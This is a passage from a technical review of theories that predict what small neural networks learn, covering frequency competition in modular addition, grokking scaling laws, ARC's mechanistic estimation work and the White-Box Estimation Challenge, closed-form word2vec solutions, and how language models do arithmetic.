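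da/dt = 2p · a · b · cos D

db/dt = p · a² · cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4b + a²/b) · sin D

The first two equations make large, well-aligned waves grow fastest. If the misalignment is more than 90°, the cosine is negative and the waves shrink at first. The third equation turns the phases towards alignment. None of the equations involves another frequency or another neuron, so each frequency grows separately, and the first to start growing rapidly dominates the neuron. He and colleagues call this a "lottery ticket mechanism", where a frequency's ticket is its starting size and misalignment.

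The equations assume squaring neurons that learn from the full addition table in infinitely small steps. They also assume starting weights so small that the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, which keeps the neurons from affecting one another.

When a and b start out equal, we can solve for the time at which the waves at each frequency would grow without limit. The approximation fails before then, but the times still show which frequency comes to dominate.

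| Starting misalignment | Take-off time, compared with perfect alignment |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 30° | 1.02 |
| 60° | 1.08 |
| 90° | 1.21 |
| 120° | 1.44 |
| 150° | 1.97 |

The take-off time is also inversely proportional to the starting size, so a frequency that starts 90° out of line but 25% larger takes off before a perfectly aligned one. Random weights usually vary more than this. If they follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of a wave's starting size is about half its average, so size may determine the winner more often than alignment does. He and colleagues' theorem about the winner covers only the case where all frequencies start at the same size. In that case, the frequency with the smallest misalignment wins with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows.

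The equations also predict that, in the limit of many neurons, the final phases will be spread evenly around the circle if the starting phases are. This even spread is required for the unwanted waves to cancel. Alignment happens early. The output wave only about triples while the misalignment falls from 90° to 1°, so the weights can still be small enough for the assumptions to hold.

### How well the predicted winner matched

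He and colleagues trained their main network, with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, on the full table. Each neuron had a single frequency, and all 11 frequencies appeared. This fits the theory, but they had observed these patterns first and built the theory to explain them.

To study the race between frequencies, they switched to neurons that square their input and gave them small starting weights. They plotted all the frequencies of one neuron during training, and the winner had started with a fairly large size and a small misalignment. They also mapped how large a wave became after 10,000 steps for a range of starting sizes and misalignments, and the map had the predicted shape. Neither plot shows how often the predicted frequency won across a whole network, where guessing would be right for about 9% of neurons.

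Squaring neurons also train unstably, because a few with well-aligned phases outgrow the rest and dominate the output. ReLU neurons train reliably but follow the equations only approximately. When He and colleagues started ReLU neurons with a single frequency k, small waves appeared at 3k and 5k in the input weights, the same multiples that make up Swaroop's near-square waves. In the output weights, they appeared at 2k and 3k. By their theorem, this leakage shrinks with the square of the multiple, but the theorem also restricts the output weights to odd multiples, which contradicts the wave they observed at 2k. A direct calculation places the restriction on the input weights instead.

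*Probability-Signature Dynamics* compares real training with a set of simplified equations run from the same starting weights, using the full table for p = 7 and 50 neurons with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of them. This was a forecast because the equations never used the trained weights. But it was an easy one, because p = 7 has only three frequencies and guessing would be right a third of the time. The score also covers only about 25 neurons, because it leaves out those that never developed a dominant frequency.

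### Deriving the waves from the data

He et al. describe the weights as waves because earlier studies had found waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from the training data. For a fixed first number n, the data pair each second number m with the answer m + n, which is m shifted by n places. Early in training, with small weights, the main part of each weight change depends on the data only through these shifts.

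Two shifts give the same result in either order. Operations with this property share a set of basic patterns, and each operation only multiplies each pattern by a number. For shifts around a circle, these patterns are waves. Writing the weights as sums of these waves gives separate equations for each frequency, much like those above.

The same method works for XOR on the numbers 0 to 63. XOR compares two numbers' binary digits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Its basic patterns equal +1 or −1, depending on whether a chosen set of binary digits contains an even or odd number of 1s. Trained networks did develop neurons dominated by one such pattern, so the method is useful beyond addition. However, the group theory that Chughtai and colleagues applied to trained networks leads to the same patterns for XOR.

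The derivation also depends on the curvature of the activation function at zero. It therefore predicts that networks with a linear activation or tanh, which have no curvature there, will not generalise, and they did poorly in the paper's experiments. Swaroop's tanh networks did generalise, probably because they had biases, which the paper's networks lacked.

The theory also predicts that weight decay acts as a threshold, because a frequency survives only if it starts growing rapidly before the decay shrinks it. The value of the threshold had to be found by experiment. The experiments used networks with 2,000 neurons, p = 113 and 10% of the training labels wrong. Without weight decay, the networks only memorised the training data. With weight decay of 0.0001, they learned both the rule and the wrong labels. At 0.0005 they learned the rule and dropped the wrong labels, and at 0.001 training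 failed.

### When the inputs set the order

With one-hot inputs, every frequency is equally strong in the data, so the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. *Alternating Gradient Flows* studies inputs in which some frequencies are stronger than others. It represents the number n by a fixed pattern of p values, shifted by n places. The theory predicts that the network as a whole will learn the frequencies in order, from the strongest in that pattern to the weakest.

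It divides neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and active ones. Each dormant neuron turns towards the wave that would best reduce the current error. When a neuron's weights grow large enough, it becomes active, the loss drops and the active neurons readjust. The process then repeats with the remaining error.

The test used p = 20, 18 squaring neurons and a pattern containing frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. In the theory, the loss at each stage is the sum of the squared strengths not yet learned, divided by p, so it should fall in steps from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and then to 0. The minimum waiting time for a frequency is proportional to the inverse cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the minimum eight times longer for neurons that start at the same size. A numerical simulation of the theory closely followed the real training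 run.

The input pattern determines both the order in which a network learns the frequencies and the loss levels, so both can be predicted before training. This holds when the starting weights are very small and the network trains on the full table, and the derivation assumes that all the neurons for one frequency become active together. For one-hot inputs, the prediction gives no order because every frequency has the same strength.

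### How much data and how long

Theories that assume the full table can't predict grokking, since they leave no unseen pairs. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, covers training on part of the table and describes three stages:

1. The output layer fits the training pairs using the hidden layer's random features, so the network memorises.
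2. The remaining error signal changes each hidden neuron separately. Each neuron climbs an "energy" function, which measures how closely its activations are related to the right answers. For squaring neurons and the full table, every peak of this function is a single wave.
3. The neurons begin to affect one another. Similar neurons move apart, and training concentrates on the missing frequencies.

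With too little data, the peaks change and a neuron may climb towards memorisation. Tian proves that a random training set of roughly p log p pairs is enough to preserve the single-wave peaks. The share of the table that a network needs should therefore fall in proportion to (log p)/p, or by a factor of about 3.6 between p = 23 and p = 127. Experiments with 2,048 neurons and 20 seeds matched this scaling for prime and composite p. The theorem does not specify the constant of proportionality, so it cannot be used to calculate the exact share needed for a given p.

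Near the boundary, the outcome also depends on the learning rate. With 20% of the table for p = 127, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 produced waves, while 0.005 produced memorisation. Tian also predicted from the theory that starting the output weights at zero would remove noise from the first error signals and speed up learning. It did so for p = 41, 89 and 127, and in deeper networks the gain was up to tenfold.

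One prediction about unseen pairs follows from the architecture alone. A network that uses the same lookup table for both inputs gives n + m and m + n the same logits. If it has memorised 75% of the addition table for p = 23, it should also be right on about 72% of the unseen pairs, the ones that appeared in the training set in reverse order. He et al. observed about 70% at this stage.

Several studies try to predict the delay before generalisation. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a delay that is inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate, so doubling either should halve it. Earlier experiments had already found this relation. In small transformers trained with AdamW, the size of the weights fell exponentially after memorisation, as the theory predicts, but at only about a quarter of the rate predicted for plain gradient descent. The constant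 of proportionality therefore has to be measured. The exponential curve explained a median of 97% of the variation, but this median covers only the 39 fits that explained more than 90%.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates the delay between memorisation and generalisation to how much larger the weights are after memorisation than after generalisation. The relation held for addition and multiplication. On sparse parity, which asks whether a few selected bits contain an odd number of 1s, the weights grew instead, and all 15 networks generalised without a delay. To forecast the delay with this law, one would need to know the final size of the weights in advance, which an exact weight solution might supply. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a power law to the delays in 384 training configurations. The fit may help with planning runs,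 but it does not derive the delay from the weights.

The training loss may not show that a network is about to generalise. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks with 512 ReLU neurons for p = 31. Before training, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. In that window, every network stayed correct on all its training pairs and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while its accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

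The hidden layer changed throughout. The share of its variation that depended only on n + m rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, compared with 0.40 in Gromov's formula. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a new output layer to the training pairs, it reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. So the features can be used to predict generalisation when the loss can't. However, these networks were trained with an unusual method that fixes the length of each gradient step, so the weights can keep moving however small the gradient is. The accompanying theorems start from specially constructed weights, and no one has proved that networks with ordinary random weights ever reach such a state.

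### The learning rule can change the solution

Knowing which algorithm a network will learn is not enough to predict how many neurons will carry it out. *Grokking Can Be Steered* trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons for p = 31. All the learning rules that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm. With the optimiser Adam, the first hidden layer had an effective size of about 154 neurons, measured by how evenly the output weights were shared. Rescaling the gradients so that every neuron received an equally strong training signal raised the effective size to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

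The effective size varied little between random seeds but a lot between learning rules. Of eight other optimisers tested, only Nero, which rescales each neuron separately, spread the computation over nearly the whole layer. The paper's explanation is that a neuron stays in use when its training signal is strong compared with weight decay and similar effects. This resembles the threshold in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, but here the optimiser changes both the training signal and the effects it is compared with.

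The starting weights don't fix the number either. When the researchers switched the learning rule after grokking, the same network reorganised, and its test accuracy stayed above 95%. Networks that used fewer neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their spare neurons, while networks that used more were less affected by random deletions. Gromov's formula allows both kinds of network, and the equations of He and colleagues describe plain gradient descent, so neither would have predicted the difference between them.

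### Forecasts and fits after the fact

The studies differ in how much they fixed before looking at the trained networks.

| Result | Fixed in advance | Taken from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, p = 113 | Waves in the order of exponents | Which frequencies, and how many |
| Winning frequency, p = 7 | A winner for each neuron | Which neurons to count |
| Order of learning, p = 20 | Order and loss levels | Nothing essential |
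| Data needed to generalise | Shape of the curve | Its height |
| Delay with AdamW | Dependence on weight decay and learning rate | The constant |
| Generalisation at a flat loss, p = 31 | The window of updates | The size of the changes |

A theory built to explain a known pattern may be right, but its agreement with that pattern is weak evidence, because researchers would have kept revising the theory if it had disagreed. This applies to the single-frequency neurons of He and colleagues, and to the explanation in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* of why the loss on wrongly labelled examples falls faster at first, which Liu and Lu had already observed. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan state explicitly that, for deeper networks with p = 47 and 61, they fixed the criterion in advance but chose the window after seeing each run, which makes success easier.

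### A fair test

The frequency race is the easiest prediction to test properly. Researchers could save the starting weights of new networks, calculate the winning frequency for every neuron and publish the list before training. A random guess would be right only 3.4% of the time for a modulus of 59 and 1.8% for a modulus of 113. The full equations should also have to outperform two simpler rules, one that picks the frequency with the largest starting wave and one that picks the best-aligned frequency. If size alone predicted the winners just as well, the phase part of the theory would add little to the forecast. Neurons that never develop a dominant frequency should count as misses unless the theory predicted that.

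The test should include squaring, GELU and ReLU neurons, with several seeds for each. The equations will probably work best for squaring neurons and small starting weights, and gradually increasing the starting weights would show where the equations fail. A separate test should change the optimiser, because that breaks the assumption of plain gradient descent.

For the amount of data, one could fit the missing constant on moduli up to 71 and predict the boundary for larger moduli. For the delay, one could fit the constant on a single modulus and learning rate, predict all the other settings, and score the predictions on every run, including those that never generalise or don't fit an exponential curve.

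## Small trained networks that resist an exact account

Modular addition suits exact formulas because the task is symmetrical and its input table is finite. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment nonprofit, has published networks without these advantages in *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of recurrent networks and transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks. These networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, compared with 74,496 in one of Swaroop's modular addition networks, but ARC has failed to explain one that has only 432.

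The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Their hidden activations h start at zero and change with each number they read:

h ← ReLU(W h + u x)

Here x is the latest number, u holds the input weights, and W holds the recurrent weights. After the last number, the logits are V h, one for each position. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution.

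The task has symmetries. For example, shuffling the numbers moves the answer with them, and doubling them all doesn't change the answer. But the network can't treat all positions alike, because the first number passes through W at every later step while the last number never does. It's also impossible to run the network on every possible input, because the inputs are real numbers.

### Two standards for an explanation

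ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, a number deduced from the network's structure instead of inferred from sampled runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis predicts that a network's average output over all n-bit inputs is 0, but 100 test runs all return 1. Sampling suggests an average of about 1, but the mechanistic estimate would rise only to 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the analysis connects those 100 inputs to the others.

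One of the two ways ARC judges these estimates is to compare their squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Random sampling is hard to beat on small networks because each run takes so little computation, only about 2,900 multiplications for the 432-weight network. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, 1,000 random inputs typically give its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points, and 100,000 inputs to within 0.07. Since a single estimate can be close by luck, ARC averages the error over many networks, made by adding noise to the weights or by training from other random seeds.

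The other standard is surprise accounting, which counts coincidences in bits. A check that had a 50% chance of succeeding by luck adds 1 bit, and one with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. The total covers every check in the explanation, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. The amount of optimisation is hard to measure, but it can't exceed the space needed to store the weights, which is 320 bits for ten 32-bit weights.

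### A network with ten weights

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has two hidden neurons and takes two numbers as input, so the second-largest number is the smaller one. The network makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 inputs.

ARC rescaled the neurons so that their input weights were +1 and −1, which doesn't change the network's output. Each neuron then has a recurrent weight between −1 and 0 to itself and a weight of at least 1 to the other neuron. The plane of inputs (x₀, x₁) divides into six wedges, and the difference between the logits is a linear function within each. In four of the wedges, only one neuron is active at the end, and the weights guarantee the right answer.

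Both neurons are active in the other two wedges, which contain the line x₀ = x₁. There, the difference between the logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, and a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. Because they aren't exactly equal, the network's decision boundary tilts slightly away from the line, and the network is wrong in the slivers between the two. These slivers cover 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or about 1 part in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach similar precision.

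The explanation costs about 40 bits:

- 10 for the signs of the weights
- 4 for whether each recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 for which coefficient is larger in each of the four wedges with one active neuron
- 22 for the two near-equalities.

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation used in training, which probably had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal. The count depends partly on how the explanation is written. The four comparisons of coefficients follow from the sizes of the recurrent weights, so an explanation without them would take 36 bits.

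The analysis also leads to an exact weight solution:

u = (1, −1), W = (−1, 1; 1, −1), V = (1, −1; −1, 1)

where semicolons separate the rows. After the second number, the two neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The logits are therefore x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second, and the smaller number always gets the higher score. For the inputs 3 and 5, the logits are 2 and −2. The formula also explains the trained network, which has the same signs and the same arrangement of wedges. In the exact version, the two wedges where both neurons are active have shrunk to nothing.

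### From 32 weights to 432

| Weights | Hidden neurons | Numbers read | Accuracy as trained | Accuracy of hand-made network | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) | No |

ARC no longer considered it adequate to check every linear region of the 32-weight network separately. It used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and its estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC is less certain that this explanation meets the surprise standard.

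This approach fails for the largest network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The surprise would far exceed the number of bits in the weights. ARC therefore looked for individual neurons with a recognisable function, and found two that receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. If we call their activations A and B, each new number x changes them as follows:

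A ← A + B

B ← ReLU(x − A − B)

Both updates use the old values of A and B. The sum A + B is always the largest number so far, or 0 if none has been positive. For the sequence 1, 3, 2, the pair (A, B) starts at (0, 0) and becomes (0, 1), then (1, 2), then (3, 0), with sums of 0, 1, 3 and 3.

Three more neurons use this pair. One measures how far the latest number falls below the maximum so far, while the other two use a maximum that leaves out one recent number. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC extended this idea to a hand-built network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

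But the hand-made network doesn't explain the trained one. The trained network has 16 hidden neurons, so it is too small to contain the whole 22-neuron design. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-made ones, and most of the 11 neurons outside the group of five have dense connections that are hard to interpret. Even for the five, the descriptions are approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complex neurons.

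Even an exact solution to a task may not explain a network trained on it. In modular addition, researchers could build an idealised version of a trained network from its own frequencies and phases. ARC instead took an idea from five of the trained network's neurons and designed the rest itself. The trained network makes nearly five times as many mistakes as ARC's design, which doesn't explain the difference.

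ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-weight network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling. Several readers have since described more of the network's neurons, but they relied mainly on observed activations and did not deduce an accuracy estimate from the weights. ARC had announced no solution in its posts up to late September 2026.

### Were modular addition networks already understood?

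ARC acknowledges that earlier work on modular addition and group operations aimed at full understanding. One could argue that this work succeeded for networks trained on modular addition, and that ARC has merely chosen harder tasks, but whether it succeeded by ARC's standards depends on the network.

The reply is right about networks that follow an exact formula. For p = 113, comparing a network's weights with the six-neuron formula can certify that the network is correct on every input pair, and it takes about as much computation as running the network on three input pairs. Testing three sampled pairs would fall far short of establishing this.

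The evidence is weaker for ordinary trained networks. For many group networks, sampling would have given far better estimates than the guarantees Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved, though comparing a guarantee with an estimate is somewhat unfair.

A fairer test is to use the accuracy of the idealised network as the estimate. This would work well for Swaroop's networks trained on correct labels, but it would fail for those trained with 30% wrong labels. These networks got almost every unseen pair wrong, while their idealised versions got most of them right. Averaging over networks with noisy weights, as ARC does, should expose such failures, because a good method has to track how accuracy changes with the weights.

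Surprise accounting is also hard to satisfy with an explanation that covers every weight. If a weight could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance that it falls within 0.02 of the formula is about 1 in 50, or 5.6 bits of surprise. The roughly 114,000 weights of the network for p = 113 would add up to about 640,000 bits. Guessing the answers to all 12,769 input pairs correctly would involve only about 87,000 bits. The explanation would therefore contain more surprise than the accuracy it explains, and would pass only if training had applied that much optimisation. An explanation based on looser checks might do better.

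Researchers understand the algorithm, and they understand constructed networks completely, but they have not met ARC's standard for most trained networks. Still, someone who wants to edit a network may learn more from a partial account of its algorithm than from an accurate estimate of its performance. ARC itself says "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

### Estimates without a readable explanation

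ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read the explanations of large networks. In *Competing with sampling*, an explanation is a formal object that may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm uses it to calculate the estimate.

Structure can make estimates of the probability of rare failures very efficient. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. An algorithm that uses this structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million samples in total.

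ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, roughly no larger than its weights, that lets a mechanistic algorithm do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC requires the algorithm to perform well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. In a more practical version, a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

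### Wide networks with random weights

ARC started with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. Their algorithm takes the random weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

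With one hidden layer, we can calculate the network's average output exactly without running it. Each hidden neuron receives a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs, which also has a normal distribution. Its standard deviation s is the length of the neuron's weight vector. After ReLU, the neuron's average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Multiplying these averages by the output weights and adding them up gives the network's average output.

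In deeper networks, the values entering later layers no longer have an exactly normal distribution, so Wu, Lecomte and colleagues track cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm updates the cumulants up to order K, layer by layer.

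For a fixed number of layers, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. The best version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same small error. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling when K reached 4.

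The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, its relative error was below 30%, using as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. A sample of that size would almost certainly contain no such events.

These are estimates rather than guarantees, so they avoid the compounding worst-case errors that weaken compact proofs. But they depend on the weights being random. As ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. ARC hopes to update that advice at every training step but has no general method yet. The 432-weight network also falls outside the result because it is narrow and reuses the same weights at every step. ARC expects this reuse to make estimation much harder even when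 the weights are random.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

To improve on these methods, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest in May 2026. Participants submit programs that receive the weights of random ReLU networks and estimate the average activation of each neuron. The score is the squared error in the last layer, reduced by up to half if the program uses less than the full computing budget. AIcrowd allows any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

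The warm-up round of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with eight layers of 256 neurons, and Phase 1 increased the depth to 32 layers. The budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. Most of the best Phase 1 methods were variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread directions, which improved the score by a factor of 4.2 over ordinary sampling. The same set works for every network, so the inputs do not depend on the weights.

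Mechanistic methods improved but were still less accurate than sampling at this depth. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, describes a new mechanistic method from Team Puffi that had 77% less error than ARC's third-order method. Its error was still about eight times that of sampling with evenly spread directions.

Combining the two approaches worked better. In another entry, Team Puffi used a mechanistic estimate at layer 9 to correct the sampled averages at layer 32, which reduced the error by about 18%. The entry scored about seven times better than ordinary sampling. These comparisons cover only published methods. jamesrahenry also reports that a final rescore removed two entries from the top of the public ranking whose errors were too low for any published technique to explain.

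The Phase 1 results show that depth was a serious obstacle for the methods people tried. They don't refute ARC's conjecture, which is only that a good mechanistic method exists, not that anyone has found it. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to help methods based on cumulants. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of layers. The new dimensions make L/n eight times smaller, which would reduce this bound by a factor of 512 for a third-order method. A mechanistic win in Phase 2 would therefore be weaker evidence of progress on depth than one in Phase 1 would have been.

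Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. The final ranking depends on a private test with new networks, and no final results for either phase appear to have been published by early December.

### Can anyone find the explanations?

Even with a complete solution for random networks, we would still need to find explanations for trained ones. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues that an explanation of limited size must focus on what matters most, and that nobody knows how to decide what that is. A reply from ARC's side says that ARC's newer plan, which uses a family of estimators for different computing budgets, no longer seems to need this step.

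In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says it is very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. But he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity through training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

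## Exact results for language data and language models

Natural text has no rule like "return the remainder of n + m" that researchers could use to work out a network's weights. But they have derived the learned weights of one simple kind of language model from statistics of the text.

### Word embeddings from co-occurrence counts

A word embedding model gives each word a list of numbers, its vector. Training word2vec, the best-known such model, raises the dot product of two words' vectors when the words appear near each other in text and lowers it for words paired at random. The trained vectors can complete analogies. For example, king − man + woman gives a point close to queen.

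Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close relative of word2vec. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, P_i the probability of word i, and x the dot product of their vectors. Word2vec's loss contains log(1 + e^(−x)) for real pairs and log(1 + e^x) for random ones. They replaced both terms with polynomials that match them near x = 0, and weighted the data so that every pair of words counts equally. Apart from constants, the loss for a pair is then

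(x − M_ij)², where M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

M_ij is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do.

Training therefore pushes the table of dot products toward M. The two can't match exactly, because the vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words. M can be split into independent patterns (its eigenvectors), each with a strength λ, and the best fit keeps the strongest ones, one per dimension. A word's coordinate in a dimension is its value in the corresponding pattern times √λ. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change their dot products, so the fit stays the same.

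The solution also shows that, during training from tiny starting weights, the patterns emerge one after another, strongest first. A pattern of strength λ whose squared size starts at s² reaches half its final value after a time of (1/λ) · ln(λ/s²), so doubling its strength roughly halves this time.

Karkada and colleagues tested this on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The last column shows agreement with human ratings of how related two words are.

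| Vectors | Analogies completed | Agreement with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Trained on the simplified loss | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Calculated from M, without training | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Calculated from log(P_ij / P_i P_j), negative values set to 0 | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| Calculated from log(P_ij / P_i P_j) | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The last two rows come from older theory. Word2vec would match the logarithm exactly if its vectors had enough dimensions. But the logarithm falls without limit as two words appear together less often, so a fit with few dimensions wastes most of its capacity on pairs that rarely appear together. M avoids this problem because it never goes below −2.

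The three strongest patterns correspond to biography, government and geography in both word2vec and the simplified model, while those ranked around the hundredth are hard to interpret. The solution is exact for the simplified model, which only approximates word2vec, and it depends on weighting pairs equally. There is no known efficient general method for finding the best fit when pairs have arbitrary weights. The derivation for random starting weights also contains a step that Karkada and colleagues expect can be proved but have not proved.

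Unlike Gromov's formula, this one needs measured data. For 10,000 words, M has about 50 million distinct entries, while the vectors contain only two million numbers. The formula explains exactly how training turns counts into vectors, but not why English has those counts.

### Why the months form a circle

For some groups of words, a simple rule can replace the counts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Moving both forward by a month therefore leaves their entry in M almost unchanged. Modular addition with p = 12 has the same symmetry, and as in that case, the patterns in M are pairs of sine and cosine waves, so the months lie on a circle.

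If co-occurrence declines exponentially with distance, the size of the nth wave is proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ measures how slowly it declines. The slowest wave is the largest, which is why a two-dimensional plot shows a plain circle. For the months, one fitted number thus replaces a table of counts. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. Both shapes matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

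Symmetry among the months only partly explains their circular arrangement. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months (excluding May, which has other meanings) from the statistics, 1,000-dimensional vectors still placed the months on a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach", which also depend on the time of year, carry enough information to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

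The formulas become less exact as the data become less regular. US states are unevenly spaced, so the patterns for a map require numerical calculation. Language models also adjust a word's representation to its context, which a theory of fixed vectors can't describe. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to a simplified model that predicts the next word, but it builds on exact training solutions that assume a squared-error loss, which language models don't normally use.

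Finding that a language model represents the months as a circle doesn't establish that it adds modulo 12, though such a circle would suit a network that does. Researchers have given two apparently incompatible explanations of how language models do arithmetic.

### Addition with waves

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models with six to eight billion weights (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B) add two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a helix, which combines a straight line that rises with a and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where the period is how much a increases before the circle repeats. The helix uses nine functions of a.

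One test patched the fitted helix into GPT-J in place of the real activation for *a*. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with about as many terms. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised it by only 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activation, so GPT-J must also represent numbers in other ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models use the clock algorithm for addition. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for a and b together, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate how the neurons combine the two helices into one, which Nanda and colleagues had also left unexplained.

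They also ran an idealised version of part of the network, replacing the inputs of 4,587 important neurons with fitted waves and straight lines and setting all other neurons to their averages. This version performed about 75% as well as the same neurons with their real inputs. The real inputs were enough for 80% of the prompts, so the idealised version would complete roughly 60%. Each neuron's fit has 27 adjustable numbers, compared with four in Gromov's formula. The fits use about 124,000 numbers in total, for a task with only 10,000 possible questions.

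### Addition with many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that they use no single algorithm for arithmetic. In their account, each important neuron responds to a simple pattern and slightly raises the logits of matching answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others might respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. No neuron singles out 158 on its own, but together they raise its logit the most. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

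In Llama 3-8B, the circuit they found preserved 96% of the correct answer's relative logit. They sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of heuristic. The matching rule was lenient, requiring just over 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron and those that fitted the pattern. Deleting all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and usually affected other prompts less.

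This account explains errors poorly. Prompts the model got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than those it got right, and only slightly less total support for the correct answer. A list of heuristics with no formula for their combined strength can't predict which sums the model will get wrong.

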